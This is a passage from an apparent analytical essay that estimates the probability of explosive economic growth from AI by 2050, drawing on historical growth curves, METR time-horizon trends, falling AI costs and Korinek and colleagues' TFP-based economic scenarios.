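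Falling fertility explains fairly well why growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century. Another possible explanation is that new ideas became harder to find. Davidson examined both and concluded that falling fertility mattered more, because in several standard models growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept rising with output, even with ideas as hard to find as they are now. The same models imply that growth will slow this century as populations level off, unless something such as AI takes the place of the extra people.

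### How Davidson used the record

Davidson examined whether economic history rules out explosive growth before 2100. He compared a "standard story", which extends the steady growth of the past 150 years, with an "explosive growth story", which extends the acceleration of the past 10,000. He gave the standard story more weight for the near future, because its data are better and more recent, and the explosive growth story more weight over longer periods. He also described an "ignorance story" for people who trust neither theory. In this story, growth has risen greatly before for reasons nobody fully understands, so it could do so again.

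He got his probability by multiplying two estimates. He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI before 2100 at more than 30 percent, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third, which gives more than 10 percent. An appendix to the same report gives his own estimate as about 30 percent. The two figures are compatible because the first is a lower bound, but people who cite the report should say which one they mean. Both date from 2021, and the estimate for advanced AI is the most out of date.

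Davidson also corrected a flaw in the long-run curves, which ignore how fast the economy is growing now. With Roodman's values of B and T, the formula for the growth rate gives 1 / (0.55 × 21), or 8.7 percent, for 2026, but the world economy is growing at about 3 percent. Davidson's version starts from the actual recent rate and puts explosive growth about 40 years later. He trusts it more than Roodman's. The correction greatly affects a forecast for 2050 because it moves the expected date of explosive growth from just before that year to several decades after it.

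### Objections to the long-run curves

The ancient data are very poor. Roodman's figure for world output in 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 a year. Most estimates for years before 1800 are made this way, so the "output" series for that period is largely a population series. The population figures are also rough. Kremer took his early ones from Edward Deevey and from a historical atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Different authorities give similar numbers, but Equitable Growth warns that this doesn't make them correct.

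Critics also suspect that the curves mostly reflect one event, the Industrial Revolution. Yakovenko found that von Foerster's simple curve fits population only from about 1700 to 2000. A slower curve fits the previous eleven thousand years and reaches infinity in 3130. A forecaster with perfect data in 1700 would therefore have predicted an infinite population more than a thousand years later than one using the data since. Roodman's test of his own model also supports this suspicion. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. In similar tests, output was also unusually high in 1870 and 1913, and unusually low at every data point since 1990.

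Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reports that Kremer's model may no longer yield this kind of accelerating growth with newer population data. He also thinks the model exaggerates how much innovation drove growth before modern times. In the discussion below the essay, Roodman objects that Garfinkel mainly tests whether B equals one, although any value above zero leads to an explosion. But Roodman concedes that growth may speed up in separate episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are over. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth* on Cold Takes, calls the fit with accelerating growth reasonable but ambiguous. That seems about right, since the data clearly show that growth is much faster now than in antiquity, but not whether it climbed smoothly or jumped once or twice.

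Long-range predictions about technology also have a poor record. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and wrote in 1909 that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, a critic of such predictions, made a mistake in the other direction. In 2005 he fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72 percent, but in the United States it has passed 92 percent. These are selected examples, so they don't provide an error rate. Fisher and Severini's more important point is that choosing an exponential or an S-shaped curve already assumes most of the answer. The same is true of a confident forecast of 2 percent growth until 2050.

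Extrapolation sometimes works. Hanson fitted his models to the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts for the twentieth century with the actual 37-fold growth in world output. One version forecast 35-fold growth, but the version he prefers forecast only 22-fold growth.

### The case for steady growth

Clancy and Besiroglu count growth as explosive only if the tenfold rate lasts at least ten years. Clancy puts the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20 percent if AI can do most or all human tasks, and Besiroglu puts it at 65 percent. Besiroglu thinks such AI is about 80 percent likely this century. Applying that figure to both estimates gives overall probabilities of 8 to 16 percent for Clancy and 52 percent for Besiroglu.

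Clancy uses a simple model to show how a century of automation could leave growth unchanged. In the model, every research task is necessary, and each needs 1 percent more labour every year because ideas get harder to find. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, the workers they replace can provide exactly the extra labour that the remaining tasks need. Automation then keeps growth at 2 percent instead of raising it. To raise growth, AI would have to automate tasks much faster than earlier machines did, or automate all of them.

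Besiroglu agrees about the condition and expects AI to meet it. He argues that engineers had to design earlier machines one task at a time, while a general AI system could take over many tasks at once, and that companies can buy computing power much faster than a country can raise workers. Clancy's historical examples are strong evidence that automation doesn't always accelerate growth, but much weaker evidence about the effects of full automation.

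### Turning each comparison into a probability

Here, a "break" means a lasting shift to much faster growth, whatever the cause, and the period considered is the 24 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2050.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate for the United States. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next *m* years at *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). The country has gone 156 years since 1870 without a lasting break in growth, so the rule gives a 24/181, or 13 percent, chance of one in the next 24 years. This estimate is high because the rule starts by assuming that a yearly chance of 90 percent is as plausible as one of 1 percent. A common alternative, which starts with more weight on yearly chances near zero and near 100 percent, gives about 7 percent.

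The estimated chance of another break in world growth depends on whether the forecaster counts years or doublings of output. There have been two great breaks, farming and industry, in 12,000 years. That is a chance of 2/12,000 a year, or 0.4 percent over the 24 years to 2050. But if breaks depend on how much the economy has grown, as Hanson supposes, the forecaster should count doublings. On Roodman's figures, output has doubled about 16 times since 10,000 BCE, or eight times per break. At 3 percent growth, the world economy will double once more by 2050, so the chance is about 12 percent, roughly 30 times the estimate from counting years.

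If six of roughly 150 poor economies began rapid catch-up growth in the past 75 years, the chance that a given one would do so in a 24-year period was a little over 1 percent.

| What the forecaster counts | Break by end of 2035 | Break by end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| World: two breaks in 12,000 years | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Catch-up: six take-offs among 150 economies in 75 years | 0.5% | 1% |
| World: two breaks in 16 doublings of output | 5% | 12% |
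| United States: no lasting break in 156 years | 5% | 13% |
| Britain and the United States: three changes of trend in about 420 years | 6% | 16% |
| Roodman's curve: first year of 30% growth | just over 10% | about two-thirds |

The last row is based on Davidson's report, where the model's median date for the first year of 30 percent growth is 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065. The row above it uses Philippon's changes of trend, which were all far too small to count as severe change, so the 16 percent is better read as the chance of a change on the scale of electricity than one on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

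These estimates don't deserve equal weight. The calendar count gives a Stone Age year the same weight as one with millions of working scientists, and the catch-up count concerns countries in a very different position from the United States. The rule of succession and the count of doublings are cruder than they look, but they rest on different evidence and both give about 10 percent. Roodman's curve has fitted badly since 1990, but even a small weight on it raises the estimate noticeably. A forecaster who starts at 10 percent and gives the curve a one-in-ten chance of being right gets 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 67, or about 16 percent. One in ten is probably too much, because actual growth is already so far below the curve. A starting probability of 10 to 15 percent by 2050, and about 5 percent by 2035, is a fair reading of the record for someone who knows nothing yet about AI.

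## Estimating what AI will be able to do, and when

To improve on the starting probability from history, a forecaster needs to know what share of paid tasks AI can do to a standard that customers accept and for less than a person would charge. Exam scores are a poor guide to that share. An AI could outscore every lawyer on the bar exam and still be unable to run a case, because the exam doesn't test finding documents or questioning a client.

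Suppose work done on a computer earns 60 percent of all wages. If AI can do 40 percent of that work acceptably, and three-quarters of that 40 percent more cheaply than people, it can take over 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.75, or 18 percent, of paid work. Nobody measures this share directly, so forecasters must estimate it from narrower measures.

### Time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures how long a task AI can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the average time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. An AI agent then tries every task several times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task for a human, *t*:

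log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = α − β log₂ *t*

A more capable agent has a higher α, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which *p* is one half. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the AI can manage, not how long the AI works on them, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because the best models could complete nearly all the old ones, and it called any estimate above 16 hours on the old tasks unreliable. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*,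 had warned in April that METR's time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. They also depend on the choice of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set, gives a similar doubling time of 4.8 months but a horizon of 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, about three times METR's estimate.

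Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early progress was less impressive than it looked, but this barely affects the recent trend, because difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. A bigger concern for the longest tasks is that METR often has only an expert's guess at how long they take people.

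Forecasts based on the trend have done fairly well so far. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

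### Extrapolating the trend

If the horizon is 27 hours and doubles every *D* months, it reaches a length of *L* hours after

*D* × log₂(*L* / 27) months

A working year is about 2,000 hours, so a month of work is about 167 hours. Reaching a month takes 2.6 doublings from November 2026, and reaching a year takes 6.2.

| Doubling time | A month of work | A year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (the current pace) | September 2027 | October 2028 |
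| 7 months (the pace from 2019 to 2025) | June 2028 | July 2030 |
| 14 months (half the 2019–2025 pace) | December 2029 | February 2034 |

The seven-month figure comes from METR (2026). These dates depend far more on the doubling time than on today's horizon. If the estimate of today's horizon is off by a factor of 2.3, the dates move by only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace.

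There are good reasons to expect the doubling time to lengthen. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Companies could increase spending on this quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it was a large part, so the analysis predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November.

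Money is another limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. The product of the three, "effective compute", grows about 11-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, that rate would fall to 4.5-fold. The horizon's doubling time would then stretch from 3.6 months to about 5.8, assuming that each tenfold increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by a constant factor. AI that speeds up AI research would tend to shorten the doubling time.

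### Why success half the time is not enough

Imagine a firm that gives a task to an AI, checks the result, and has an employee redo it if it is wrong. Let *w* be the cost of having the employee do it, *c* the cost of running the AI and *v* the cost of checking. The firm saves money only if

*c* + *v* < *p* × *w*

If a ten-hour task costs $600 in wages and the AI succeeds 50 percent of the time, the firm saves money only if running the AI and checking its work cost less than $300 in total. If the AI costs $50 and a proper check takes an employee five hours, the total is $350, so the firm loses money by using the AI. At a 90 percent success rate the limit rises to $540, and the firm saves money. On METR's tasks a computer program does the checking, so *v* is close to zero, but in most offices checking is a large part of the work. The formula assumes that the check catches every mistake.

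Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon a lot. If an agent ran the same risk of a fatal error in each hour of a task, a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent success would shrink to just under 9 hours at 80 percent and 23 minutes at 99 percent. Actual failures are less evenly spread. When METR tested GPT-5, a model from 2025, on tasks near the limit of its ability, the model always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. A firm that learned which tasks were in the reliable third could hand those over without much checking.

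METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because the instructions are complete and nobody needs to know the project's history or talk to a colleague. METR compares its human testers to new hires, who take longer than someone familiar with the work. Agents did much worse when people judged the overall quality of their work than when automatic tests did. In the November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models had still improved within a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

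Data from inside AI companies suggest how large the gap is. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents, working without help, completed about 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Assuming a constant risk of failure throughout a task and a typical task length of three hours, the horizon rose from about 1.4 hours to 2.7. The October horizon is a tenth of METR's figure, and the doubling took more than seven months. At 80 percent success, the gap looks wider still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google, and finds that the gap is growing.

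At the pace of progress METR currently measures, a constant 33-fold gap would delay the dates in the table by only a year and a half. A growing gap is more serious because it means that agents are improving more slowly at real work than METR's trend suggests. However, staff probably give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

### Paid projects and AI research

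The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to measuring paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

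The odds of success on freelance projects rose from about 1:39 to 7:10 in 13 months, a 27-fold increase. A second increase of that size would bring the success rate to 95 percent by the end of 2027. But two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the remaining projects may be the hardest. Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most work because the client has already written down what to do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

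AI companies have handed over more of their own work to AI than anyone else has. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to a securities filing reported by Infobae. Writing code is only part of research, however. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads most of that research and development by the middle of 2027.

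METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, probably mostly because AI was helping. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR (2026) had also tested Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. AI companies are probably the most favourable setting for AI, because their users are experts and their work is largely code, so their figures are better read as an early view of what other firms might do than as a sample of the economy.

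### The falling cost of a given level of performance

People will keep doing tasks that AI can do only at great expense, but not for long if AI prices keep falling as they have. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In its most striking example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Genewein and colleagues also cite a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cautiously assume that the underlying cost of computing falls 4-fold a year. Even at that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

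OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, at list prices, which is more than almost any employee earns in a day. If prices fell 13-fold a year, the same use would cost $185 a day after one year and $14 after two. At the cautious rate of fourfold a year, it would cost $600 and then $150. The researchers may well spend the savings on newer models and harder problems, so the trend is most informative about work that AI already does well, where cost is unlikely to be a long-term barrier. AI is also getting faster. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, in about 40 minutes a task, while the previous model scored 65.7 percent in 75 minutes.

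### Physical work

None of these measures covers work done by hand. Robots have long welded car bodies and moved shelves around warehouses, where every object is in a known place. In 2026 they became more flexible. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. This was a proof of concept, and 96 percent is low for a factory. At that rate, a robot handling 60 parts an hour would make a mistake every 25 minutes on average.

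General-purpose language models can also control robots, but less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Neither test resembles jobs like repairing a boiler in an unfamiliar house or lifting a frail patient out of bed, where the surroundings differ every time and a mistake can injure someone. No result from late 2026 shows that robots can do this kind of work reliably.

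Physical work also needs its own forecast because working software can run on millions of computers within days, while each robot has to be built, powered and repaired. Even if an AI could do every office job, nurses, electricians and cooks would still be at work.

### When experts expect human-level AI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

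Two founders of Google DeepMind expect the milestones they define to arrive much sooner. Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, was two to three years away (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*). Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with 65 percent as a provisional estimate (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). Legg defines this as an AI that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do, which is much less demanding than outperforming the top tenth of specialists in surgical planning, tax law and editing.

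The word "every" alone could account for much of the 20-year difference. Suppose there are 400 non-physical occupations, and the dates at which AI masters them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. AI would then master the last occupation about nine years after the typical one. With a standard deviation of six years, the gap would be almost 18 years, so a panel could consistently expect AI to master the typical occupation in 2032 and the last one in 2050.

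Differing definitions don't fully explain why the forecast dates differ. Hassabis gives an early date even though he has proposed a test that few professionals at the 90th percentile could pass, in which an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. He and Legg know about unreleased systems, but they also run a company that benefits from high expectations. Even *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg co-wrote, allows that human-level AI may take longer than a few years. The panel answered before most of the year's advances, including the new horizon measurements and the rise in the Remote Labor Index, so its dates deserve less weight than they did in the spring.

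### From capabilities to probabilities

Economic forecasts can use the date when AI can complete most month-long projects done on a computer, to a standard that firms accept and for less than people cost. This is a more useful milestone than mastery of every occupation. The capability path is rapid if AI reaches it by the end of 2030, moderate if between 2031 and 2040, and slow if later or never.

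To estimate the date, the forecaster multiplies a month of work by a factor for how much harder real projects are than METR's tidy tasks, then puts the result into the extrapolation formula. Based on OpenAI's figures, this factor seems to be about ten at 50 percent success. Requiring higher reliability and including work outside software could raise it to 100 or 1,000.

| Doubling time | Weight | Markup of 10 (35%) | Markup of 100 (40%) | Markup of 1,000 (25%) |
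|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 30% | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 7 months | 35% | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 |
| 14 months | 20% | 2033 | 2037 | 2041 |
| Progress stalls | 15% | after 2040 | after 2040 | after 2040 |

The weights are judgements, and readers can substitute their own. The seven-month doubling gets the most weight because it fits both the long-run trend and OpenAI's data on real work. Each cell's probability is its row's weight times its column's. Adding up the cells gives 42 percent for the rapid path, 38 percent for the moderate one and 20 percent for the slow one. Most of the slow path's probability comes from the chance of a stall, which can't be estimated from a trend line.

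The expert panel provides a check that doesn't rely on extrapolating the trend. Because this milestone doesn't require every occupation, subtracting about ten years from the panel's medians gives a midpoint near 2040. That might correspond to probabilities of 15 percent for the rapid path, 35 percent for the moderate and 50 percent for the slow. If the panel gets a quarter of the weight and the extrapolation the rest, the combined probabilities are 35 percent rapid, 37 percent moderate and 28 percent slow.

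Forecasters need a separate estimate for robots on each path, because better AI would help to design and control them. If the chance that robots can do most manual work reliably and cheaply by 2040 is 60 percent on the rapid path, 30 percent on the moderate path and 10 percent on the slow path, the overall chance is about 35 percent. Much less evidence supports these estimates for robots than the ones for office work.

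## Calculating the gain from automating a given share of work

Suppose contract reviews make up 1 percent of all spending in the economy, and AI cuts the cost of a review by 30 percent. Doing the same number of reviews then takes fewer people and machines, which frees resources worth 0.3 percent of GDP for other work. Total factor productivity (TFP), the amount the economy produces with a given supply of people and machines, therefore rises by about 0.3 percent.

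The economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that this multiplication holds quite generally. By his theorem, a small productivity gain in one activity raises the whole economy's TFP by the size of the gain times the activity's share of spending. The proof assumes an efficient economy, in which competition keeps prices in line with costs, but forecasters can apply the theorem without knowing which firms supply which others.

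### The formula

To apply the theorem to AI, economists add up the gains on all the tasks that AI affects:

TFP gain ≈ labour share × share of tasks AI affects × share of instances where people use it × saving on each

An instance is one performance of a task, such as a single contract review. The formula includes the labour share because it weights tasks by the wages paid for them, and wages are only about 60 percent of the economy's income.

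Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, give an example in which AI affects 30 percent of tasks, people use it on 40 percent of the instances, and it saves 0.45 on each:

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or 3.2 percent

The 0.45 is a change in logarithms. It means that the cost of an instance falls by 36 percent, since e^(−0.45) is 0.64.

GDP rises by more than TFP because higher TFP raises the return on investment, so firms invest more. If capital grows in step with output and the number of workers stays the same, output growth equals TFP growth plus 0.4 times output growth. Output therefore rises by the TFP gain divided by 0.6, so a 3.2 percent gain in TFP raises output by 5.4 percent. The TFP formula gives the same answer whether AI helps workers or replaces them, but GDP rises further if AI replaces them, provided firms can get the extra capital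 and the workers find other jobs.

### Why two estimates differ tenfold

Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) used this formula to estimate that AI would raise TFP by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel also used it to check their analogy with past technological revolutions, and got 6.8 percent. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares their inputs.

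| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share in exposed tasks | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

Exposure contributes most to the gap. Raising exposure alone to 60 percent would triple Acemoglu's estimate to 2 percent. Changing only the profitable share would raise the estimate to 1.4 percent, and changing only the saving would raise it to 1 percent.

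The two exposure figures come from different ways of rating jobs. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who in 2023 rated individual tasks by whether language models could greatly shorten them. Another team that rated tasks got 18.5 percent. Aghion and Bunel took their 60 percent from economists at the International Monetary Fund, who rated the abilities that jobs require. That figure isn't a share of GDP, and treating it as one assumes that the exposed tasks aren't concentrated in a few sectors.

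Acemoglu's figure of 20 percent now looks too low for a ten-year forecast. Korinek and colleagues estimate from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude that AI already affected about 14 percent of tasks by late 2025, even when tasks where it only assists are counted as half. A figure of 20 percent would leave little room for growth over the rest of the decade. The 60 percent figure is close to the share of US workers in office, professional, sales and management jobs, so using it means assuming that AI will reach nearly all of that work.

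Both profitability figures come from one study of computer vision, in which Svanberg and colleagues found that AI was worth its cost in 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu keeps that share for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel assume computing costs fall 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent after ten years. If costs fell 50 percent a year, the share would reach about 80 percent. Epoch AI's 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given benchmark score is a 92 percent drop, so the higher shares seem more realistic, although firms also have to pay for checking the work and connecting AI to their systems.

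The estimates of savings come from a few early experiments. Acemoglu averages a 14 percent gain among customer-service staff in their first month with an AI assistant and a 40 percent gain among professionals doing writing tasks. Aghion and Bunel use the 25 percent gain that the customer-service staff reached later, and add an experiment in which programmers gained 56 percent. Acemoglu left that experiment out because its task was so narrow. All these figures measure extra output rather than lower cost. A worker who produces 40 percent more per hour at the same wage costs only 29 percent less per unit.

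Acemoglu thinks even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the experiments concern tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Harder tasks depend on context and lack such a simple measure. OpenAI's figures support him, since its agents can handle only much shorter tasks in the company's own research than on METR's tests. But the experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, and AI has since become far better at paid freelance projects. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the methods, reports that Anthropic applied the same framework to data from Claude and estimated productivity growth of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points a year. However, users choose which tasks to bring to Claude, so the savings on those tasks are probably larger than on others.

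Aghion and Bunel also combine the lowest and the highest values they found for each input, and get a range of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year. Even the top of that range implies growth in output per person of only about 3.7 percent a year, after dividing by 0.6 and adding Korinek and colleagues' rate of 1.67 percent without AI. The formula doesn't determine how quickly the gain arrives, and if the same total came in five years instead of ten, growth would be 5.8 percent a year, enough for a high-impact outcome.

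### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

In a September 2026 paper for the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues add jobs, wages and a timetable to the formula. In their model, AI affects only cognitive jobs, which include management, professional, sales and office work and employ 62 percent of workers. The rest do work such as construction, cleaning and personal care.

Each scenario depends mainly on five inputs. Three are in the formula. The other two are the share of AI's work that it does without a person and the number of new tasks for people that appear for every task AI takes over.

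| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of instances where people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in the cost of each instance | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI's work that it does outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

All three scenarios start in mid-2026 with AI affecting 14 percent of tasks and people using it in 10 percent of the instances of those tasks. The 10 percent figure is set well below the share of firms that use AI at all. Multiplying the two percentages gives 1.4 percent of work. By 2030 this share rises to 4 percent in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one.

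The starting values come from data, but the 2030 values are assumptions, some of them based on history. In the United States, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, but over the next 30 years there were about half as many new tasks as automated ones. The modest scenario uses this later ratio, 0.5. Claude is already given a whole task in about half of its chat app conversations and about three-quarters of the requests it receives from other companies' software.

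| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | – | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
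| Wage in cognitive jobs | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Wages lag behind output because when a machine takes over a task, the whole wage for that task goes to the machine's owner, even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than the worker. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. Electricians and nursing assistants do well because AI cannot do their work and demand for it rises as the economy gets richer.

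The gains from AI could in principle cover workers' losses. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep cognitive workers' total income where it would have been without AI. Workers do worst when AI is widespread but not much cheaper than they are. In one variant, GDP is 7.2 percent higher but income from work is lower by 4.3 percent of GDP, and protecting cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of the gains.

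The unemployment figures depend heavily on how quickly wages adjust. The main results assume that each year, wages in cognitive jobs close half the gap to the level at which everyone could find work. In the extreme scenario, if these wages adjusted at once, they would fall 42 percent below the path without AI, and 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If closing half the gap took about seven years, wages would hardly fall below that path, but 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

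Even the extreme scenario does not reach the employment threshold for a high-impact outcome, which is a drop of ten percentage points in the share of people aged 25 to 54 with jobs. Its unemployment rate of 11.9 percent implies a drop of about seven points, or nine to ten with the stickiest wages. But the model probably understates the drop, because it assumes that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for another.

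The extreme scenario also requires enormous investment. Capital in the model is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, or $117 trillion in 2030 without AI, so 56 percent more would be an extra $66 trillion. Building that between mid-2026 and 2030 would take about $19 trillion a year on top of normal investment, roughly half of what the country would produce. The substantial scenario needs about $4.6 trillion a year. Korinek and colleagues accept that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply, but they expect investors around the world to pay for computing equipment, which takes only a year or two to build. When they make capital respond a third as strongly to higher returns, the GDP gain shrinks from 32 to 21 percent in the extreme scenario and from 8.3 to 6.4 percent in the substantial one. The extreme scenario is therefore hard to believe by 2030, though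 less so for a later date.

Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios, so the results cannot serve as a forecast until someone does. The substantial scenario is in the middle, and the median answers in a survey of US adults published with the model come close to it, but neither fact shows that it is the most likely. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek expects the next year or two to show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing.

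Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits if investors and governments believe that AI will soon matter a great deal. It also supplied some of the data. However, the equations and inputs are public, and Acemoglu, Moll and other outside economists commented on a draft, though nobody asked them to endorse it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists criticisms that remain open. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others felt that the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Some doubted that jobs exposed to AI would shrink at all. People outside the industry also wanted this kind of work. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that in July more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Acemoglu, had urged governments to make research on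 AI's economic effects a priority.

### Where the method fails

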